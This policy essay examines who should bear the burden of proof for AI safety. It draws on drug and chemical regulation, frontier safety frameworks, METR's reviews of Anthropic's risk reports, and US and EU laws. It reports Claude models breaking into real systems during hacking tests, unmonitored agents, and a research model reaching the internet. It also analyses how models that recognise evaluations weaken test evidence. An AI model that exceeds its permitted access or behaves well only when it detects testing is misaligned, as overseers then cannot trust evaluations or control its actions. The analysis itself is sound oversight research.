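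Erick Turner and colleagues measured this kind of selection in 2008, using 74 trials of antidepressants that companies had registered with FDA. FDA judged 38 of them positive, and the companies or their researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they published 3 as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive. The companies had run all the trials, but they couldn't choose which ones FDA knew about.

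A regulator that does its own tests has no product to sell, but it may struggle to get samples and data, and it has to compete with other government programs for funding. The EPA spent hundreds of thousands of dollars just to write a rule requiring others to test. Companies also marked some information as confidential in about 95% of their notices on new chemicals, which made it harder for outsiders to help.

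If the developer carries the burden of proof, missing evidence counts against it. The bioflavonoid company lost because it had no evidence. Besides being fair, this rule gives developers a reason to publish their results, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose an official knows that ten developers have run the same misuse test, and the one with the best result publishes it. The official then assumes that any developer that hasn't published is about as good as the average of the other nine. The next best therefore has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain from publishing.

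If the regulator carries the burden of proof, a developer that publishes nothing can keep selling its product, so even the best of the ten may see no point in publishing. Unravelling also stops if the regulator can't tell whether a developer ran the test. A developer can then hide a bad result by claiming it never ran the test, or avoid the risk of one by not testing.

### When a firm would rather not know

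*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models how a firm divides its resources between developing a product and finding out how harmful it is. The more the firm puts into studying the harm, the more likely it is to learn how harmful the product is, but the less likely it is to finish the product. Whatever it learns about the harm becomes public. If the harm is still unknown once the product is on sale, a regulator can investigate. The regulator can fine the firm only if someone has established the harm, but it may also have the power to ban the product without proof.

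For society as a whole, a product of unknown harm should stay on sale if its total value to consumers and the firm exceeds the expected harm. The regulator in the model cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profits, so it is too cautious. A legislature can correct this by setting the right fines, limiting the investigation budget, and allowing bans without proof only when the expected harm exceeds the product's total value.

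Under those rules the regulator behaves ideally, but the firm doesn't look for harm. When the expected harm is below the product's total value, the firm can sell as long as the true harm is unknown, and discovering it would only bring a fine. When the expected harm is higher, the firm could avoid a ban by discovering that the true harm is tolerable. But the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly take the firm's whole profit, so the firm gains nothing by looking.

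To make the firm look for harms in its product, the legislature has to let the regulator ban products without proof of harm, and keep fines low enough that the firm still profits if it reveals a tolerable harm. The regulator may then ban some products that should have stayed on the market. The approach fails if the expected harm is less than consumers gain from the product, because then even a cautious regulator won't ban it.

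Figueroa and colleagues give numerical examples for a product worth 1 to consumers and 1 to the firm. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigating the product's risks. Under the best available rules it spends nothing, because the wrongful bans needed to change that would do more harm than good. When the expected harm is 1.65, the best rules permit bans without proof, and the firm spends 38%. Raising fines alone wouldn't have led the firm to do this, and could have made it less willing to investigate.

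Strict approval before sale has the opposite problem. Suppose a firm divides its resources between investigating a product's harm and developing the product, and its chance of succeeding at each task equals the share of resources it devotes to it. If the firm can sell only after establishing the harm, it will choose the share p for investigation that maximises p(1 − p), which is one half, so it finishes the product only half the time. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that such firms investigate too much from society's point of view, which resembles Peltzman's complaint about drugs.

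Competition also affects how much firms search for harm. In another example, a firm without rivals would put 47.5% of its resources into the search. If two firms compete for the whole market and the one that invests more in development almost always wins, neither searches at all. If luck plays a large part in who wins, each puts about 31% of its resources into the search, and together they are slightly more likely to discover the harm than the single firm would be.

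The history of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) fits the idea that firms avoid bad news. The law required companies to report evidence of a substantial risk but rarely required them to look for it. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that submitted overdue reports, and it received more than 10,000, so some companies had evidently looked for risks and not reported what they found.

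The model excludes that behaviour by assuming that every finding is made public. It also assumes that a product does no harm while the regulator investigates, and therefore understates the harm of releasing first and checking later. The conclusion that the firm should never carry the whole burden depends partly on that assumption, so it is weak support for releasing a product that could do great damage in its first month.

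### Safeguards on the developer's evidence

Drug regulation has accumulated several protections against selective evidence, and some have worked better than others.

Registering a trial before it starts lets others see when its results go unreported. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. The share reporting a significant benefit fell from 57% before 2000, when researchers began to register such trials and state their main outcome in advance, to 8% afterwards. Other changes may have contributed, but a drop that large suggests that researchers had been picking the outcomes that looked good. A company can also agree on a trial's design with the FDA in writing. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the agreement can't change once testing begins unless the company consents in writing or an FDA director finds a substantial new scientific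 issue.

With raw data, a regulator can redo the company's analysis. Drug companies routinely give the FDA records of individual patients, and the 1962 law allows officials to inspect and copy the records companies must keep. By contrast, people checking REACH files often had only study summaries.

Independent replication guards against luck as well as dishonesty. The FDA traditionally asked for two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, it would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts. But the same company usually pays for both trials, so replication protects less well against a flaw in how the company designs them.

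Penalties for concealment work only if governments impose them. American law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for failing to report the results of certain trials. But a 2020 study by Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had reported results on time for only 41% of the trials where they were due, and regulators had not yet fined anyone. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, then a record for EPA but a small sum for the company, to settle claims that it had withheld evidence about a toxic chemical used in making Teflon. The 1962 law's threat to withdraw approval over any untrue statement of a material fact is probably a stronger deterrent.

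These penalties should be separate from fines for the harm itself. If a developer pays as much for a danger it reports early as for one it hides, it has little reason to report dangers or even look for them. A sensible schedule would be lenient about dangers reported early and severe about hidden ones.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI developers have the same advantages as drug and chemical companies. Their safety tests also cost little compared with training a frontier model, so requiring them to look for risks would hold back innovation less than it does in the drug industry, where trials are a large part of the cost. Figueroa and colleagues recommend making firms in this situation responsible for looking for risks, and give digital platforms as an example. Their result on competition is a reason to make this work compulsory, since a developer that expects the most capable model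 to win the market will be tempted to skimp on it.

The old TSCA arrangement looks especially bad for AI because a regulator that needed two to ten years to obtain a test would get the results long after the developer had replaced the model. TSCA also left existing products alone while regulating new ones, which would matter less for AI because existing models soon become obsolete. Published weights are an exception, since people can keep using them indefinitely.

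The drug approval process suits diagnostic software, which has a stated use, a group of patients and a measurable result. A general-purpose model is more like the solvent methylene chloride, for which EPA had to consider 53 uses. A model may have thousands, many of which its developer never imagined, so FDA's method of approving a product for the uses on its label can't easily be applied to it.

An AI system may be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do. Successful AI tests are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of successful drug trials.

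The economic model also doesn't carry over completely. It covers products, such as asbestos, that a firm can't easily change once it has found a harm. An AI developer can often patch a system that it runs on its own servers, so it has more reason to look for harms because it may be able to remove them instead of paying for them. The economic model also assumes that development gets steadily harder, or at least has no sudden jump near the end. Figueroa and colleagues warn that technologies with "emergent capabilities", which appear abruptly as a system grows, may break this assumption, and the model might then not give a single prediction.

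Tests of AI models should be easier to replicate than drug trials. Repeating a drug trial means recruiting new patients and waiting, often for years. A second team with access to the same model can rerun a developer's test in days and add tests of its own. The main obstacle is that the team needs the developer's permission, which a law could require the developer to give.

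## What frontier AI developers have shown and what outside reviewers made of it

Several frontier developers now let outside teams examine part of their safety evidence, mostly on terms the developers set. Each developer gathers that evidence under its own frontier safety framework, a public document describing how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

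### How a framework divides the burden

A framework typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests every new model against the thresholds. It can release the model with ordinary precautions unless the tests show that the model has reached a threshold. In that case, the company has to add stronger safeguards and show that they are good enough.

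The burden of proof shifts at the capability threshold. Doubt favours release below the threshold, because no further steps follow until someone finds the dangerous capability, but it should count against release above it.

Miotti, in *Taking control*, a paper written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, argued that these policies reverse the normal burden of proof in high-risk industries. A nuclear operator has to show that its plans are safe, whereas these policies leave auditors to show that a model is dangerous. Auditors would need a complete list of dangerous scenarios and a reliable test for each, and nobody has either. Even if they found a danger, the company might have no safeguard that worked. Miotti wanted governments to require developers of large models to show that the models are safe, and to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar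 bill would pause work.

The main current frameworks still have the structure Miotti criticised. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. According to *The Conscience Fallacy*, Anthropic's July 2026 framework recommends that the whole industry require a strong argument that models with some capacity for subterfuge won't carry out catastrophic sabotage.

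But the most capable models have crossed some of the thresholds, so the company now bears the burden of proof for those dangers. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI suspected this before it had enough evidence to be sure. Miotti's objection is weaker for hacking than it was in 2023, but it still applies in full to dangers that nobody has set a threshold for.

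### What the company loses if it fails

A framework assigns a real burden of proof only if the company gives something up when it can't show that its safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic weakened that part of its policy in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an objection from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals do, if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. There is a case for that, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But although Anthropic still has to argue that its models are safe, it can now go ahead if the argument falls short.

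Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar looseness across the industry. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, they scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

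| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best commitment on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, which companies could improve without any new science. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who could veto a release.

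Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. That makes the burden of proof easy to meet, because a reviewer can't show that a risk exceeds a limit the company never set. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown dangers, which is where the presumption in favour of release matters most.

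The scores have limits. They measure what companies promise, which may be more or less than what they do, and the criteria build on earlier work by one of the same researchers. A young industry was likely to compare poorly with nuclear power. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its 34% describes an old version. Even so, the 54% figure is hard to dismiss, because at least one company had already accepted each of the commitments behind it.

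### Who judges whether the burden is met

Under a company framework, the developer mostly has to convince itself that it has met its burden of proof.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026) connects this to the meaning of "safe". An international standard for safety engineering defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's values determine what is tolerable. The frameworks instead test whether a model stays within boundaries that its developer set. Meta, for example, commits to proceeding only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. The paper calls this security rather than safety, because a company can enforce its own rules perfectly while the public faces a risk it never agreed to.

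The paper proposes that if someone reports a harm, a developer that keeps its methods secret should have to show that its model didn't cause it. Developers that registered their training practices with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognised standard. Shifting the burden this way would help injured people who can't see the developer's records. It could also make a developer liable for harms it didn't cause if its logs couldn't rule them out, so a law would probably need to require some evidence from the injured person first. The proposal also applies only after a harm that someone can report, which would be too late in a catastrophe.

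### Anthropic's argument for "low" risk

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning than most developers. It issues a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One model in the report, "Model 2", was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had not released it, but staff were using it heavily to write software and produce training data.

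The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, is close to a safety case. Eight claims support its conclusion. They include claims that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that they are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder kinds.

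The second of these rests on four lines of evidence: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, its examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports "unlikely" at most, and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately strong lines of evidence can together make a very strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that was good at hiding its aims would undermine at least two of them. It would pass the tests, and if earlier models had been equally good at hiding theirs, Anthropic would have been wrong to be reassured by its experience with them.

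Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The company attributed the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic chose the higher rating when in doubt, as a party with the burden of proof should.

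Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the assessment. Clymer and colleagues would call this a deference argument, since it relies on the judgement of an AI adviser. Because the adviser was one of the models under assessment, its approval should count for very little, though its criticism could be useful.

Anthropic's risk report discloses plenty that a company trying only to look good would have left out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several of these disclosures, including an instance of agents running without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. The disclosures are a reason to think Anthropic wrote the report in good faith, though it could still be wrong about its models.

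### METR agreed, for its own reasons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

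If METR had been a regulator, its decision would have depended on the standard of proof. A best guess that the risk is low meets a "more likely than not" standard, but a regulator who had to be clearly convinced would probably have refused approval, given those doubts about the methods.

METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe regardless of its alignment, but its successor may not be. Anthropic could reuse much of an argument based on good safeguards or reliable alignment for the next model. An argument based on limited capability has to be made again for each model, and eventually it will be false.

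METR worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples left out of the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anybody who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring, whatever Anthropic's reasons for the omissions. The terms of the review weren't ideal either, since Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and Anthropic could redact it or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR kept its conclusions.

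In February, Anthropic reported a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of staff who used the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

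Anthropic had the burden of production under its own policy, so it is strange that METR supplied some of the evidence. Relying on the absence of public reports also favours release by default, because fewer reports appear when few people have looked. That absence was reasonable support for a model that had been in use for months, but it couldn't support a decision about a new one.

### When a model recognises the test

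In March, METR had reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In its August report, Anthropic lists the same problem as a limitation and accepts that it may be more common than the company believes.

In the earlier example, the chance of danger has to fall from 5% to 1% before the official approves. If every acceptable system passes a test and only 10% of dangerous ones do, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.5%, so the official approves.

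Suppose half of dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well throughout. Those systems all pass, along with 10% of the rest, so 55% of dangerous systems pass. A pass then lowers the probability of danger only to 2.8%, so the official has to refuse. One pass stops being enough once about 10% of dangerous systems can recognise the test.

More tests of the same kind would barely help. They would eventually catch all the dangerous systems that don't recognise the tests, but the half that do would keep passing, so the probability of danger would never fall below about 2.6%.

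| Share of dangerous systems that recognise the tests | Probability of danger after one pass | After any number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | Approaches 0% |
| 10% | 1.0% | Never below 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.8% | Never below 2.6% |
| 90% | 4.6% | Never below 4.5% |

An acceptable model may also recognise when it is being tested, so recognition doesn't show that a model is dangerous. But recognition makes passing a test less informative, which weakens the case of whichever side relies on the result. If the developer carries the burden of proof, it has to find evidence that a model that recognises tests couldn't fake, perhaps from the model's internal workings or from monitoring its ordinary use. If the regulator carries the burden, the developer can keep its weak tests and release the model anyway.

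A model can also do harm because it mistakes real conditions for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during hacking evaluations. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it real access. It is hard to know how much the false instruction contributed. Still, a developer can't assume that bad behaviour in a test is harmless just because the model had reason to think nothing was at stake.

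### A threshold that may already have been crossed

Anthropic's framework also has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, set at roughly double the pace of progress before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached that threshold, although it was less confident than it had been.

METR disagreed in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Five days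 later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The framework's presumption made a practical difference in August. METR and Anthropic may have largely agreed on the facts, since "plausible" and "not confident" can describe the same evidence. But a model counts as below a threshold until someone concludes that it has crossed it, so the uncertainty favoured carrying on as before. If Anthropic had needed to show that the model was still below the threshold, METR's finding would have been enough to trigger whatever precautions the threshold requires.

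METR had much better access for this study. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether a finding depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

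These terms solve part of the problem. METR could see the evidence, so Anthropic couldn't win the argument merely by keeping it secret. But the rest of us have to take METR's word for what the evidence shows, and METR reports that much of it could be read in several ways. Another team might have read it differently, and people without access to the evidence can't check METR's reading.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

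OpenAI has moved towards written safety arguments more recently. In September 2026 it described full safety cases as a goal. By November, when it set out its safeguards from training to release, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it goes to customers.

The November account also describes how OpenAI contains models during research. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that OpenAI can also order a job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. Claims like these suit a safety case because a reviewer with access can time the shutdown or try to get a signal out, whereas no one can test as directly whether a model shares its developer's aims.

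Under the April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the company's board oversees their decision. So everyone who can refuse a release answers to OpenAI. The four outside groups that OpenAI invited onto its premises can investigate, but they can't refuse a release.

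OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop its own work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was costly, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But it was a response to something that had gone wrong. A company that carried the burden of proof would also stop when its safety case was too weak, even if nothing had gone wrong. The new reviews will be most valuable if they sometimes lead to that kind of pause.

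### Secrecy, speed and expertise

Developers have reasonable explanations for some of this. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing evidence about it could increase the danger.

The most useful evidence is often the most sensitive. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for a sudden jump in ability between two of its models. The company was confident that the gains came from human research rather than AI assistance, but called its most direct evidence "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". It gave outside reviewers more evidence than it made public.

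This justifies keeping evidence from the public and from competitors, but not from a reviewer bound to secrecy. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a company can share evidence that way. But Anthropic still chooses the redactions, and readers can't tell which ones protect research secrets and which ones spare the company embarrassment, so it would be better if someone else had the final say.

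OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to set basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good". It also argues that AI currently gives people who defend computer systems an advantage that may not last. That makes delay more harmful, which raises B in the B/(B + L) formula. The argument is fair for a model that mostly helps defenders, but a developer that rates its own model "Critical" for hacking must also count what attackers could do with it.

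Outside review has been slow so far. METR's review of the misalignment section appeared in October but assessed the risk as of July. By October, the reviewers could no longer affect the decisions they were assessing, and the next decision was probably close. OpenAI supports giving public institutions the means to evaluate models before deployment, which would help if those institutions could work as fast as the companies do.

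Amodei defends Anthropic partly on the grounds of its expertise. Anthropic's strategy is to show that a company can build AI responsibly and so raise standards across the industry, and he believes this works much better for a company at the frontier. He points to decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and installing strict filters against biological misuse. These decisions are good evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence that it judges risks correctly, because a company can spend heavily to fix one danger and overlook another.

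Anthropic knows its own systems better than any outsider, but its first search for cases of Claude breaking into real systems missed one. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth case only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, and found no others as serious.

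## What AI laws in force require developers to show

Anthropic shares evidence with METR by choice, but the European Union and California already require frontier developers to produce some safety evidence. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws differ mainly in whether a developer must show that its precautions are good enough or only describe them.

| Law | Applies from | What the developer must show | To whom, and when | How safe the system must be | Who must prove a breach |
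|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 inside regulated products | That the system meets the Act's requirements | Usually only to itself, before release | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | National regulator, though the provider must demonstrate conformity if asked |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | That it has assessed and reduced the risks | The EU's AI Office, around the time of release | Acceptable by criteria that the developer sets and justifies | European Commission |
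| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | That it has a safety framework and follows it | The public, by the time of release | No set level | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public, by the time of release | No set level | Mainly the state attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with the main duties from January 2028 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | The public and state officials | No set level | State attorney general |

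### Europe's high-risk systems

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk based on what people use them for. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit and welfare decisions, as well as safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. A provider may not sell such a system until it has carried out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

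But for most of the listed uses, including hiring and welfare, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed an outside check, often including software that reads medical scans. Other providers have to demonstrate conformity to someone else only if a national regulator later asks, and doubt then counts against the provider.

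The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products in August 2027. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to have complied, so without them it is much harder to know how much proof is enough.

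A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasons before release, and regulators can ask to see them. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, which include most tools that score job applicants. Under the 2026 amendment, whether an AI component has a "safety function" depends on the purpose its provider gives it. In both cases, whether a provider has to prove anything depends partly on how it describes its own system.

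The amendment is stricter about sexual images of real people made without their consent and about child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not release a system that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce either unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such output, so merely describing a filter wouldn't be enough.

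### Europe's most capable models

The Act's test for general-purpose models is whether they pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from what the model can do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the necessary capabilities. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work at the same threshold, which is a tenth of the one in the American state laws.

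The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it can argue that its model is an exception. If its arguments are too weak, the presumption stands, so the provider carries the burden of proof on this point. It doesn't lose much by failing, though, because the model can still go on sale and the provider only takes on extra duties, chiefly to assess and reduce the systemic risks.

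Most developers meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. A developer that signs it must set criteria for acceptable risk, justify them, and allow a margin of safety. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report, which is close to a safety case, explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means.

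The developer still makes the first judgement and can release the model without anyone's approval. But it has to give its reasons to an official who can reject them, which a company's own framework doesn't require. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

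The Commission has to establish a breach before it can fine a developer for one. But a developer can't protect itself by withholding information, because refusing a request for it is a separate offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

How much this achieves will depend on how closely the AI Office checks developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank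 Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office could repeat the EU's experience with chemicals, where the agency checked few of the companies' files closely.

### Publishing a framework and showing that it works

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring adequate precautions, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, and would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a disaster. The attorney general would still have had to prove a breach in court.

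He signed SB 53 a year later. A California State Assembly analysis called it "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment.

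Suppose a developer says in its published framework that it will ask each model 50 questions about biological weapons and release any model that answers fewer than 45 correctly. Biologists think this limit is far too lax. A model answers 43 correctly, and the developer releases it with an accurate summary of the test. The developer has apparently complied with SB 53. The attorney general could sue if it had skipped the test or misreported the score, but the law sets no maximum level of risk that would rule out a limit of 45. Under the European Code, the AI Office could ask why the developer thought 45 was acceptable, and act if the justification was poor.

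SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that commits to a demanding test risks a penalty if it doesn't follow through. If the company says only that it "may consider" testing, a violation is almost impossible to prove. Many frameworks already contained phrases like that when SaferAI scored them in 2025.

Supporters of SB 53 would reply that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies. The law lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and gives government the means to check what they claim. The bill's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), states that its aim is more transparency and acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers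 taking due care. The law is a sensible start as a burden of production, but it leaves developers free to release a model on evidence that a regulator would find unconvincing.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version largely copies California's law.

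New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. It also gave its financial regulator the power to write further rules, so developers there may eventually have to show more.

### What the auditors will check

Illinois went further than either state when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill's text shortly before final passage (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

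The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and examines its internal controls. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". An auditor could therefore confirm that the developer in our example asked all 50 questions without having to decide whether they were the right questions. These audits still have some value, because an auditor with full access might well find agents running without the monitoring that a framework promised. Outsiders would otherwise learn of this only if the company chose to disclose it. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, a verifier would instead have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

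From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contact details, so a developer can meet this requirement without providing any safety evidence.

Penalties in Illinois go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are small compared with the European maximum, which would be €1.5 billion for a developer with €50 billion in yearly turnover. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the state's penalties, so anyone else who thinks a company has broken the law has to persuade the attorney general to act.

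California added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to use these organisations, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, unregistered people may not sell audits that assess compliance with state law, and registered auditors must meet standards of independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

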